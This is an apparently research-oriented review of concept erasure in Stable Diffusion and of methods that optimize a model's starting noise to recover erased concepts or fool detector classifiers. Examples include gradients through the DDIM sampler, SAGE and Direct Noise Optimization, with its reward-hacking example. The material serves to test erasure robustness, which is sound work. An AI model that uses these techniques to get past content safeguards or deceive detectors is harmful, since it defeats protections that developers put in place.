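# Optimizing the starting noise of a diffusion model to bring back erased concepts

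## Erased image generators and the noise they start from

A text-to-image diffusion model takes a written prompt and an array of random numbers called the starting noise. Developers who want a trained model to stop drawing some concept, such as parachutes or the style of Van Gogh, can try changing its weights, which researchers call concept erasure or unlearning. They usually test erasure by entering prompts that name the concept, using new random noise for each, and counting how often the concept still appears. Newer tests keep the prompt fixed and look for starting noise that brings the concept back, either by using a gradient to adjust the noise or by trying many random samples and keeping those that work.

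### From noise to image

Most experiments on erasure use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent diffusion model with public weights. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) presented this design. An encoder compresses images into smaller arrays called latents, and a decoder turns latents back into images. The diffusion process runs on latents, which greatly reduces computation. The latent for a 512 × 512 pixel image has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers.

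The starting noise, $z_T$, has the same shape, and the program draws each of its numbers independently from a standard normal distribution. The length of such an array (the square root of the sum of its squares) is very near √16,384 = 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Random draws therefore lie on a thin shell, and an optimizer that moves the noise well off it gives the network a kind of input that ordinary use never produces.

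The denoising network is a U-Net, a type of convolutional network. It takes a noisy latent $z_t$, the time step $t$ and the prompt $c$, and estimates the noise in $z_t$. The prompt enters the network through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies the text embedding (the prompt as a list of vectors) by two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get "keys" and "values". The image features then draw on the values whose keys they match. In training, the network receives latents of real images with known noise added, and its error is the squared distance between that noise and its estimate.

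At generation time the network makes two estimates per step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $w > 1$ is the guidance scale. This is classifier-free guidance, which evaluates the network twice per step, so an image made in 50 steps takes 100 evaluations.

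A sampler then uses $\hat\epsilon_t$ to move to a slightly cleaner latent. The sampler that matters most here is DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020). In its deterministic form the update is

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon_t$$

$\alpha_t$ is the share of signal in the latent at step $t$. It is close to 0 at the start of sampling ($t = T$) and 1 at the end ($t = 0$). (Many later papers write it $\bar\alpha_t$.) The fraction is the network's current estimate of the finished latent, and the last term adds back the right amount of noise for the next step. Samplers usually skip most of the time steps used in training, in which case $t-1$ means the next step visited. At the end, the decoder turns $z_0$ into pixels.

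Older samplers add fresh random noise at every step. Deterministic DDIM adds none, so for a given prompt and model, the starting noise determines the image. The whole process can be written as a function of the starting noise $z_T$ and the prompt $c$, $x = G(z_T, c)$, which lets one study how the image $x$ changes with $z_T$. Song and colleagues also found that images made from the same starting noise with different numbers of steps share their high-level features, and that blending two starting noises gives a sensible blend of the two images. The starting noise therefore affects much of the image's content as well as its fine texture.

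### How developers erase a concept

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the standard example of erasure by fine-tuning. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues described it in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). It needs only the concept's name. At each training step the model under edit produces a partly denoised latent for that name, and a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, makes its two estimates on this latent. The edited model then learns to output

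$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

when it gets the prompt. This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed: whatever the word "parachute" used to add to the estimate, the edited model now subtracts, with strength $\eta$. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which suits a named art style, and ESD-u trains the other layers, for concepts that should vanish whatever the prompt mentions. Training takes 1,000 updates on one latent each. Those latents come from the model under edit, so as erasure takes hold they presumably look less and less like the concept, and the late updates teach the model little about states that do.

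UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), involves no training loop at all. It changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, and because these act linearly on the text embedding, the best new matrix has an exact formula. Bui (2025), in *Erasing Concepts*, a set of lecture slides, gives the objective in one line:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2$$

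$W_0$ is the old matrix, $E$ the set of concepts to edit and $P$ the set to preserve. The target $v_i^*$ is the output of $W_0$ for a replacement concept. After the edit, "parachute" produces the keys and values of something harmless, while the words in $P$ keep theirs. The calculation uses only text embeddings, not images or noise.

Other methods first choose which weights to change. *SalUn* (2023) uses gradients to find the weights most relevant to the concept, then fine-tunes only those on noisy latents paired with text. These can still be a large share of the model, about 40% of its parameters when the concept was parachute.

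The last kind trains against an adversary. AdvUnlearn, from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), alternates between finding prompts that bring the concept back and updating the model to resist them. It also uses a set of unrelated prompts to preserve image quality. It worked best when it updated the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. That version leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the network must still have whatever ability it had to draw a parachute.

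*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) erases a concept in two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept and searching adversarially for a text embedding that restores it, only to collect a set of strong embeddings. The second discards the edited model, returns to the original and erases the concept once, steering away from all the collected embeddings. "Anchor" phrases limit the damage to other concepts. For example, MBZUAI's *A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer* describes keeping "parachute in the sky" as a positive concept so that removing "parachute" does not degrade images of skies.

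Any deliberate search in the five methods is over text, and noise is either drawn at random or not used. This made sense, because attacks on erased models had mostly worked through the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues had written that nobody could circumvent ESD even with access to the weights, but this proved wrong. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, used Textual Inversion, which learns a new text embedding that makes a model draw the concept. It raised the share of images showing the concept from 4.4% to 71.2% for UCE and from 3.6% to 65.9% for ESD-x. For STEREO, whose training included attacks of this sort, the share rose only from 0.0% to 6.3%.

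### Leaks, attacks and detectors

The leak rate is the share of images that show the erased concept when the model gets ordinary prompts and random noise. Some papers report its complement, the erasure rate. The attack success rate is the share of attacked prompts for which a detector finds the concept in the output. It is not directly comparable to the leak rate, because an attack often makes several images per prompt and keeps the best, while the leak rate counts every image.

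Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran all five methods on the same 200 prompts per concept in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. The rates below are 100% minus their erasure rates. The weight and time figures come from erasing the parachute.

| Model | Weights changed (millions) | Time to erase | Leak rate, parachute | Leak rate, Van Gogh style |
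|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 76.5% | 100.0% |
| ESD | 815.6 | 3.5 hours | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| UCE | 19.2 | 1.4 seconds | 29.5% | 56.5% |
| SalUn | 429.8 | 5.0 hours | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.1 | 53.3 hours | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| STEREO | 815.6 | 2.7 hours | 1.5% | 5.5% |

The first row is odd because Li and colleagues had kept a prompt only if the original model drew the concept in five images out of five, each from a different seed. When the same model ran again on those prompts, the detector missed the parachute in nearly a quarter of the images. The most likely explanation is that the new images started from different noise. If so, the starting noise often determines whether a recognizable parachute appears, even without erasure.

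UCE leaks on 29.5% of images here and on 4.4% in the tests by Lu and colleagues, who averaged over ten objects and three art styles. A leak rate depends on the model, the prompts and the detector, so it makes little sense to reuse one paper's rate in another.

It also covers very little of the noise. The rates that Li and colleagues report are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that they generated one image for each of the 200 prompts and so tested a single starting noise per prompt, out of a space with 16,384 dimensions. Even 200 clean images are weak evidence about rare failures, since a model that produces the erased concept from one noise in 70 would still pass such a test about one time in 18. Random sampling also estimates an average, so it gives no bound on what happens at a point found by deliberate search, which random draws may practically never hit. None of this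 shows that any untested noise would produce a parachute, and most directions in the noise space may well make no difference to the concept.

The detectors are ordinary classifiers. The usual one for objects is a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Li and colleagues count an image as containing a parachute when "parachute" is the network's top prediction. For art styles, they use a classifier that predicts the artist and accept the correct label anywhere in its top ten, a much looser standard. NudeNet is the common tool for detecting nudity. Any of these classifiers can make mistakes, and an attack that optimizes hard enough may find an image that triggers the detector even though a person would not see the concept in it.

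For that reason, many papers add a CLIP score. CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It maps both to vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two, usually multiplied by 100. The score depends on which text is used. Li and colleagues compare an attack's output with the original prompt, while Lu and colleagues compare it with the name of the concept. The score is also useful for detecting erasure that badly damages the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, SAeUron, a method that suppresses selected internal features, had a leak rate of zero on all six concepts, but its CLIP score on everyday captions was 14.07, compared with 25.75 for the original model.

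CLIP and a classifier can give conflicting results for the same images. Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods, including plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the concept. After gradient ascent, the classifier detected the concept in 0.6% of images, one of the lowest rates, but the CLIP score was 24.3, the highest of the seven, which indicates the least thorough erasure.

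### Who can change the noise

A tester's options depend on their level of access. With access only to outputs, as on a typical commercial service, the tester writes the prompt but the provider draws the noise, so the tester can only get different noise by asking again. A tester who controls the noise can sometimes supply the whole array, but more often can only choose a seed. The seed selects one of the arrays that the random number generator can produce, so the starting point never leaves the shell of ordinary noise. With the full weights, the tester can compute gradients through the network and move $z_T$ in whatever direction makes the concept more likely.

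Papers on the subject tend to merge the first two levels. *The Illusion of Forgetting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every diffusion model needs starting noise as an input, just as it needs a prompt, but its comparison of attacks distinguishes only "white-box" from "black-box". A service that lets users set the seed falls somewhere between the two.

An attack that requires the full weights is a slightly odd threat, because anyone who can download an erased Stable Diffusion 1.4 can also download the original, which draws parachutes when prompted. The attack is mainly useful for diagnosing whether some starting noise can bring the concept back with the prompt fixed, and what that would imply about the weights.

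Lu and colleagues distinguish destruction-based removal, in which a model loses the ability to draw a concept, from guidance-based avoidance, in which it keeps the ability but steers away when the prompt asks for the concept. Recovering a parachute by changing the noise suggests avoidance, but only if the parachute came from the weights and the erasure had been suppressing it. If the erased model still draws parachutes occasionally, enough retries will produce one. A detector can also be fooled into reporting a parachute that nobody can see. The noise can even contain the picture itself, since 16,384 freely chosen numbers can hold a lot of information. IVO, an attack that adjusts the noise until the erased model's predictions match the original model's, starts by running the sampler backwards from a photograph of the concept the model is supposed to have forgotten.

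## Theory: carrying a score on the finished image back to the starting noise

With the prompt $c$ fixed, a tester who wants an erased model to draw a parachute can treat the starting noise as the unknown in an optimization problem:

$$\max_{z_T}\; s\big(G(z_T, c)\big)$$

$G$ is again the sampler followed by the decoder. The score $s$ can be any number that rises as the image looks more like a parachute, such as the log-probability that a classifier assigns to "parachute" or the CLIP similarity between the image and the word. The model's weights do not change. Most of these methods come from work on ordinary generators, where the goal was a more attractive picture or a closer match to the prompt. *It's Never Too Late* (2026), for instance, optimizes the noise to get more varied images from a model that keeps producing similar ones.

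### The gradient through the sampler

A deterministic sampler is a chain of functions, each turning $z_t$ into $z_{t-1}$, so the chain rule gives the gradient as a product:

$$\nabla_{z_T} s = J_T^\top J_{T-1}^\top \cdots J_1^\top\, J_D^\top\, \nabla_x s, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t}$$

$\nabla_x s$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. $J_D$ is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and each sampler step adds another Jacobian, $J_t$. For a latent of 16,384 numbers, each $J_t$ has about 268 million entries, but the program never builds these matrices in full. Backpropagation starts from $\nabla_x s$ at the right-hand end of the formula and multiplies the vector by each matrix in turn. The result is a vector of 16,384 numbers that gives the direction in which to move the noise.

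Differentiating the DDIM update gives each factor explicitly:

$$J_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\; I \;-\; b_t\,\frac{\partial \hat\epsilon_t}{\partial z_t}, \qquad b_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} > 0$$

The first term stretches all directions equally, and over the whole run these stretches multiply to about $\sqrt{1/\alpha_T}$, or roughly 15 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second term removes the part of a change that the network predicts as noise. A change predicted entirely as noise fades to almost nothing by the last step, while a change with no part predicted as noise keeps the full stretch. The product can therefore shrink the gradient along some directions and magnify it along others.

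Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024), in *DITTO*, applied this gradient to a music generator. Their loop, with a constraint added at the end, goes as follows:

1. Draw $z_T$ at random and run the sampler to a finished output.
2. Compute the score of that output.
3. Backpropagate from the score to $z_T$.
4. Move $z_T$ a small step in the direction of the gradient.
5. Constrain the new noise so that it still resembles a random draw, then run the sampler again from there.

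The score in step 2 is computed on the finished image. Older guidance methods, which adjust the latent during sampling, have to score a one-step guess at the final image, and this guess is poor early in sampling.

In the slightly older image version, *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) optimized the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 sampler steps. To constrain the noise, they rescaled it to its original length after each update. They also capped each entry of the gradient, added a little fresh noise each time and scored 16 random crops of the image. They hoped that optimizing through the sampler would change the image's content, because following gradients on the pixels themselves can satisfy a classifier without any visible change.

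One of their experiments, which bears directly on erased concepts, used classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types as the score. Most of these classes were rare or absent in Stable Diffusion's training data. Optimization brought the images closer to real photographs of the target class. FID, a distance between two sets of images, fell by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft, while one-step guidance from the same classifiers raised it in all three cases. These average improvements are small, but some individual images show the markings of the right species, which the model had failed to draw from the name alone. In another test, the score was the CLIP similarity to a photograph of a particular dog. A majority of raters accepted 14% of the optimized images as that dog in the requested setting, compared with 2% of the ordinary ones. In both cases, the score added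 information that the prompt alone could not provide. Likewise, if optimizing with a parachute classifier makes an erased model produce a parachute, some of that parachute may come from the classifier.

### Memory and unstable gradients

To multiply a vector by $J_t$, backpropagation needs the activations, which are the network's intermediate results at step $t$. Standard software keeps the activations from every step in memory, and guidance doubles their number. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 50 steps need nearly a terabyte of memory for the best models of 2023, and Novack and colleagues report that even two or three steps can exhaust a GPU's memory.

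The long product can also make gradients vanish or grow too large, and published results differ on which happens. *EasyTune* (2026), on models that generate human motion, shows the product decaying rapidly towards zero at the noisiest steps. The failure-finding method SAGE uses a shortcut to avoid vanishing gradients. In *You Only Look One Step* (2025), however, Dou, Li and colleagues found that gradients grew sharply as they backpropagated through more steps. They measured gradients with respect to the weights, which are only indirect evidence about gradients with respect to the noise. But Wallace and colleagues also suspected growing gradients when they optimized the noise itself, where a scale of 0.1 worked better than the 30 they used for one-step guidance. The formula for $J_t$ allows both outcomes, and the studies used different models, samplers and guidance scales. Capping the gradient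 prevents excessively large updates, but it cannot recover information lost when gradients vanish.

The usual way to save memory is recomputation, or gradient checkpointing. The program stores only the latents between steps, then recomputes the activations one step at a time during the backward pass. *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality* (2022) already did this. It requires one extra forward pass per network call. Wallace and colleagues rejected it because, with memory held strictly constant, the backward pass would take 50 times as long for 50 steps. This objection seems too strong, because the 51 latents of a 50-step run take up only about 3 megabytes. A program can easily keep them all, and then it needs only the one extra pass per call.

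They used an invertible sampler, EDICT, instead. It keeps two latents and updates each from the other, so the program can run every step exactly backwards and recover the earlier states without storing them. EDICT needs twice as many network evaluations, and the two latents can drift apart. Novack and colleagues report that recomputation was twice as fast and used half the memory. EDICT also has a drawback for testing an erased model, because noise that produces a parachute under EDICT may not do so under the sampler that people ordinarily use.

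A shorter chain helps with memory and stability. The tester can take fewer steps or use a distilled model, which developers train to imitate a long sampler in one step or a few. Taking fewer steps is fairly harmless because the image's main features stay the same, and the tester can check the result with 50 steps. A distilled model has different weights, so an image of a parachute from it is evidence about the distilled model, not the model that went through erasure.

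Truncating the gradient can work for fine-tuning a model's weights, but not for optimizing the starting noise. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) differentiates through only the last few sampling steps, and found that using a single step worked best. This is possible because every step uses the weights. The starting noise enters only at the first step, so a gradient cut off near the end would never reach it.

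Dou and colleagues therefore keep the first step and drop the others. They write the finished latent as the starting noise minus the sum of all the updates, and treat every update except the first as a constant. Up to scaling, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_{z_T} s \approx J_T^\top\, J_D^\top\, \nabla_x s$$

They prove that the error is at most $\lambda^2\rho/(1-\lambda)$, where $\rho$ bounds the gradient of the score and $\lambda < 1$ describes how fast a parallel version of the sampler converges. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the error could be as large as $\rho/2$, so the guarantee is useful only for small $\lambda$. They infer that $\lambda$ is small because parallel sampling converged within a few iterations in experiments.

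The shortcut took 1.9 seconds to compute one gradient for a latent model on an A100 GPU, against 27.2 seconds for EDICT and 17.1 seconds for AdjointDPM, which solves a differential equation backwards. Plain recomputation, which should be faster than either, was not in the comparison. In another test, Dou and colleagues changed each number in the starting noise by at most 0.1 to try to make a ResNet-50 classifier mislabel the image. The shortcut succeeded for 96% of 1,179 images, and the two methods with full gradients succeeded for about half. The images looked almost unchanged. A ResNet-50 is also the usual parachute detector, so this is a clear warning that detectors could be fooled too, although making a classifier miss the correct label is probably easier than making it report a chosen object that is not there.

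Some methods leave the sampler out of the gradient calculation. *StressDream* (2026), which steers video models used to evaluate robots, multiplies the gradient at the finished sample by a constant and uses the result as the gradient for the noise. IVO avoids the chain of sampling steps by using a loss that needs only one step.

### What one gradient costs

Making an image with 50 guided steps takes 100 network evaluations. Computing the full gradient with recomputation takes those 100, another 100 to rebuild the activations, and a backward pass. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, which adds the equivalent of 200 evaluations, for a total of about 400. A run of 100 updates therefore takes the equivalent of about 40,000 evaluations, as much compute as making 400 images.

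This estimate relies on a rule of thumb from training, where the backward pass also computes gradients for the weights. With frozen weights, the total may be nearer 300 evaluations per gradient. The estimate also leaves out the decoder and the classifier. By the same rule of thumb, Dou and colleagues' shortcut needs about 104 evaluations, because it differentiates through only one step.

A tester could generate 400 images from random noise instead. Even at a leak rate of 1.5%, the lowest for the parachute among the five erasure methods, about six of those images would be expected to show a parachute. Leak rates are averages over prompts, though, so a particular prompt may produce far fewer. The full gradient is worth computing when it succeeds within a few updates, or when random noise almost never produces the erased concept.

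### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough study of the general method in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. Starting from an ordinary random draw, they maximize $r(M_\theta(z))$, where $r$ is a reward and $M_\theta$ is the frozen map from noise to image. Their $z$ includes both the starting noise $z_T$ and the fresh noise that the random form of DDIM adds at each of 50 steps, so they optimize more than 800,000 numbers instead of 16,384. The extra numbers make the reward rise faster, but they also give the optimizer far more freedom to encode a picture in the noise.

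They prove that each update raises the expected reward if the step size is below $2/L$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Progress stops when the reward's gradient with respect to the image is zero, when changes in the noise no longer affect the image, or when the reward favours a change that the noise cannot produce. In their example of the last case, a small model's outputs all lie on a horizontal line and the reward is height, so no change in the noise can increase the reward. If erasure had removed the ability to draw a parachute, the parachute score might fail to improve in the same way. But a stalled score would not prove that the ability is gone, because the gradient can vanish at one point even though other noise would work.

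Tang and colleagues focus mainly on what they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the image falls outside what the model normally produces. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "black duck" and rewarded brightness, the average value of all the pixels. After 50 updates, the duck was white. They attribute this to the noise moving into regions where random draws almost never fall and where the network's estimates can be badly wrong. In an extreme case, starting from an array of zeros produces an image with nothing recognizable in it.

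To prevent this, they add a penalty for unlikely noise. They cut $z$ into $m$ short blocks of $k$ numbers, usually two, and compute two quantities:

$$M_1 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i \Big\rVert, \qquad M_2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I \Big\rVert$$

For random noise both should be close to zero. $M_1$ detects a shifted average, while $M_2$ detects a wrong variance or a correlation between the numbers in a block. Known inequalities bound the probability that a random draw would give values this large. For $M_1$ the bound is $2e^{-mM_1^2/2k}$, and $M_2$ has a similar one, $p_2$. The objective becomes

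$$\max_z\; r(M_\theta(z)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\log p_1(M_1(\Pi z)) + \log p_2(M_2(\Pi z))\big]$$

where $\Pi$ shuffles the numbers at random, so that the test covers many different pairings, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the tests with black and white animals, the penalty slowed the optimization slightly and kept the images much closer to their prompts.

Tang and colleagues also compared their method with making many random images and keeping the best. Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 5.37 on a score for aesthetic quality. Ten minutes of random sampling raised this to 6.53, while three minutes of noise optimization reached 7.20 and five minutes 8.59. In one minute, optimization reached 5.75 with 50 sampler steps and 6.77 with 20. The gradient is clearly better at pushing a score far beyond its usual range, but a few lucky random draws may be enough to find one image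 with a parachute.

Detectors do not always provide a gradient. Some run behind an interface that returns only a score. One answer is to estimate the gradient of the entire process by perturbing the noise and seeing how the score changes, but this needs many images and was the slowest option in these tests. The best option was a hybrid. It makes a few images from slightly perturbed noise and uses them to estimate the gradient of the reward with respect to the image:

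$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\big(r(M_\theta(z+\mu\xi)) - r(x)\big)\,\big(M_\theta(z+\mu\xi) - x\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the current image, $\xi$ is random noise and $\mu$ is a small constant. The formula weights each image's difference from the current one by the change in reward. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the estimate through the sampler. Perturbing the pixels directly worked badly for the aesthetic score, because its network scores noisy pictures unreliably. The hybrid still needs the generator's weights, so it suits a tester who has them but can only query the detector.

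Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FIND*, avoid gradients through the generator as well. For a given prompt they learn a mean and a variance for every number in the starting noise, using a policy gradient from reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_T)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the means and variances, and $\pi_\theta$ for the distribution they define. The program draws noise, makes an image and shifts the distribution towards that noise if the reward was higher than expected, or away from it if the reward was lower. A small network estimates the expected reward. The tester needs full control of the noise array but doesn't need access to the model's weights. The method yields a distribution instead of a single array, so the tester can check how often the result recurs.

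### Learning the correction once

All of these methods start again for every image. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, put the time for one image at more than ten minutes in some cases. They train a network $f_\phi$ to do the work in one pass, by predicting what to add to a random draw. The generator $g_\theta$ stays frozen, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert f_\phi(z)\rVert^2 - r\big(g_\theta(z + f_\phi(z))\big)\Big]$$

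The second term rewards good images, and the first keeps the correction small. The first term approximates the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between corrected and ordinary noise. A generator cannot increase this divergence, so limiting it for the noise also limits how far the images can move from the model's usual output. The approximation holds only if $f_\phi$ changes slowly as $z$ changes. Even if its output changes at most a tenth as fast as its input, the error bound that Eyring and colleagues prove would allow an error of nearly 90 for an array of 16,384 numbers, so the theory alone gives only a weak guarantee. They apply the method to distilled models, which keeps backpropagation short during training.

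Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, remove the need for reward gradients. In training they try several random corrections to the same starting noise, compare the rewards and make the better corrections more likely. They rescale the corrected noise to its original length. Their results for SDXL-Turbo, a distilled model that makes an image in one step, include a gradient-free search called ZeNO that starts afresh for each image:

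| Method | Network evaluations per image | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random noise | 1 | 5.339 |
| Correction of Eyring and colleagues | 2 | 5.382 |
| Correction of Kim and colleagues | 2 | 5.460 |
| Correction of Kim and colleagues, best of 50 | 100 | 5.952 |
| Ordinary random noise, best of 800 | 800 | 5.714 |
| ZeNO | 800 | 5.750 |

A single correction gains much less than a long search, but it makes a short search far more productive. In an experiment on protein structures, Kim and colleagues used about 36,000 reward evaluations for training, so training saves evaluations over searching separately for each protein only after roughly 75 proteins.

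Learned correction would be an awkward way to test whether an erased model retains a concept. In both studies, the correction network is a copy of the generator with small trainable additions. If a tester trained it to produce parachutes, the additions could learn how to lay out a parachute in the noise. Success would then be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, which can teach a model a concept even if none of it survived erasure.

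### Why length does not show that noise is typical

Rescaling to the original length is the simplest constraint on the noise, and a linear example makes clear how little it restricts. Suppose the generator is just a matrix, $x = Az$, and the score is $s = w \cdot x$ for some fixed vector $w$. Then

$$s = w \cdot Az = (A^\top w)\cdot z$$

The gradient is $A^\top w$ everywhere. Among all arrays of length $R$, the one with the highest score points along this gradient:

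$$z^* = R\,\frac{A^\top w}{\lVert A^\top w\rVert}$$

Let $u$ be the unit vector in that direction. The score of any $z$ is $\lVert A^\top w\rVert$ times its component along $u$. For a random draw, this component follows a standard normal distribution, so it is usually about 1 in size and exceeds 5 about three times in ten million. With $R = 128$, the usual length of a random draw for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the optimizer can raise the component to 128 without changing the array's length. Reaching 20, far beyond any random draw, only requires shrinking the rest of the array by about 1%.

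In the same example, let $w$ measure how much an image resembles a parachute. If erasure made $A^\top w$ exactly zero, no starting noise could raise the score. If it only reduced $A^\top w$ to a fiftieth, a random draw would score about 0.02 where it used to score 1, and the concept would seem to be gone. The optimizer could still reach $128/50 = 2.56$, a high score even for the original model. A successful attack would then show that the weights still held a trace of the concept, though one that ordinary use would never bring out.

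A real sampler is not linear, and the best direction depends on the starting noise. Kim and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained a version of their network without the starting noise as input, so that it learned one correction for all draws. It improved a little and soon stopped, while the normal version kept improving. But the geometry of length is the same for any generator, and experiments confirm that length is a weak check. Tang and colleagues built an array from four copies of the same random block. Such an array has a length of about 128, with a standard deviation of only 1.4, yet the image was poor and their probability measure was close to zero. Their penalty also worked less well with blocks of one number, which test only the average and the variance, than with blocks of two.

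*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adds a stronger check, a test of spatial frequencies, because noise can pass checks on its length and on the distribution of its values and still contain patterns that spoil the image. These tests detect only the kinds of pattern they were designed for, so if $u$ looks like random static, $128u$ will pass them all. Every random draw has a component of 128 along its own direction. Optimized noise is unusual only because the model and the score fixed that direction in advance, which a test of the noise alone can't detect.

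## Experiments on ordinary models: when the gradient fools the classifier

Optimizing starting noise against a classifier can raise the classifier's score without changing the image in a way a person would notice. The best early evidence of how often this happens comes from experiments on generators with nothing erased, where researchers optimized the noise and then had people look at the images.

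### SAGE: making an object disappear

In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023), Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues used a method called SAGE to search for failures in image generators. They gave a generator a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and looked for starting noise that would produce an image without a cat. This is the reverse of recovering an erased concept, because the model can draw the object and the goal is to find noise that prevents it. It is probably also easier, since countless different images contain no cat.

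The search adds a perturbation $d$ to an ordinary random draw $z_T$. The perturbation starts at zero, and each update is

$$d \leftarrow d + r\,\alpha\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_d L(z_T + d)\big)$$

$L$ rises as the classifiers' probability for the object falls, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The program stops after at most 500 updates and keeps every entry of the perturbation $d$ between −1 and 1. This range is loose, since a perturbation with every entry at −1 or 1 would have about the same norm as the noise itself.

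Liu and colleagues found that the gradient vanished on its way back through the sampler. Their solution was to add the perturbation a second time, at an intermediate step $t$:

$$z_t^* = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d$$

The gradient can then reach $d$ through the last $t$ steps alone:

$$\nabla_d L \approx 0.1\; J_t^\top \cdots J_1^\top\, J_D^\top\, \nabla_x L$$

This assumes that a change which helps at step $t$ also helps at the start. The opposite shortcut, used by Dou and colleagues, keeps the first sampler step and drops the rest. After the search, the program removes the extra connection and makes the final image from $z_T + d$ in the ordinary way, so a success does not depend on the approximation. The connection hardly affected the images during the search either. The classifiers' top category differed in 0.02% of 256,000 pairs of images made with and without it.

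The classifier's score was a bigger problem than its gradient. Most images that scored as failures still showed the object, but the classifier had missed it. Liu and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities from a vision transformer (a standard type of image classifier), an object detector, and DAT, a classifier that works well on corrupted images. Together, these models still made mistakes when the style changed sharply or the image contained adversarial noise. Liu and colleagues then trained another vision transformer on edge maps, which are line drawings that an algorithm extracts from photographs. An edge map keeps outlines but loses colour and most texture, so the search can lower this model's score only by changing the lines in the image.

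The main test covered 20 common objects and compared SAGE with projected gradient descent, the standard attack, which used the gradient through the whole sampler.

| Generator | Method | Success by classifier | Success by human judgement | Outliers among successful noises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Plain gradient descent | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100.0% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
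| DeepFloyd | Plain gradient descent | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100.0% | 74.6% | 14.1% |

Three raters from a pool of seven students scored each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt. An average below 3 counted as a real failure. The raters mostly agreed. For 76% of the images, at least two gave the same score and the third was within one point.

So on Stable Diffusion 2.1, at most about one in five of the successes that the classifiers reported for plain gradient descent were real. Liu and colleagues multiply the 12.5% by the share of noises that were not outliers and conclude that only 3.1% of attempts were valid. The same calculation gives about 70% for SAGE. Both figures assume that outliers are equally common among real and false successes, which nobody checked.

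The classifiers seem to have mattered more than the better gradient. In 40 runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed failures in 13 (32.5%) when the search did not use the edge classifier and in 31 (77.5%) when it did. Moving the extra connection to different sampler steps made much less difference. The human success rate stayed between 69% and 78%, about the variation expected by chance from 100 runs per setting. The plain attack may also have been at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues ran it in 16-bit precision to fit it into memory, and very small numbers become zero at that precision. An update that uses only the sign of the gradient works equally well when the gradient is tiny, but not when it has been rounded to zero.

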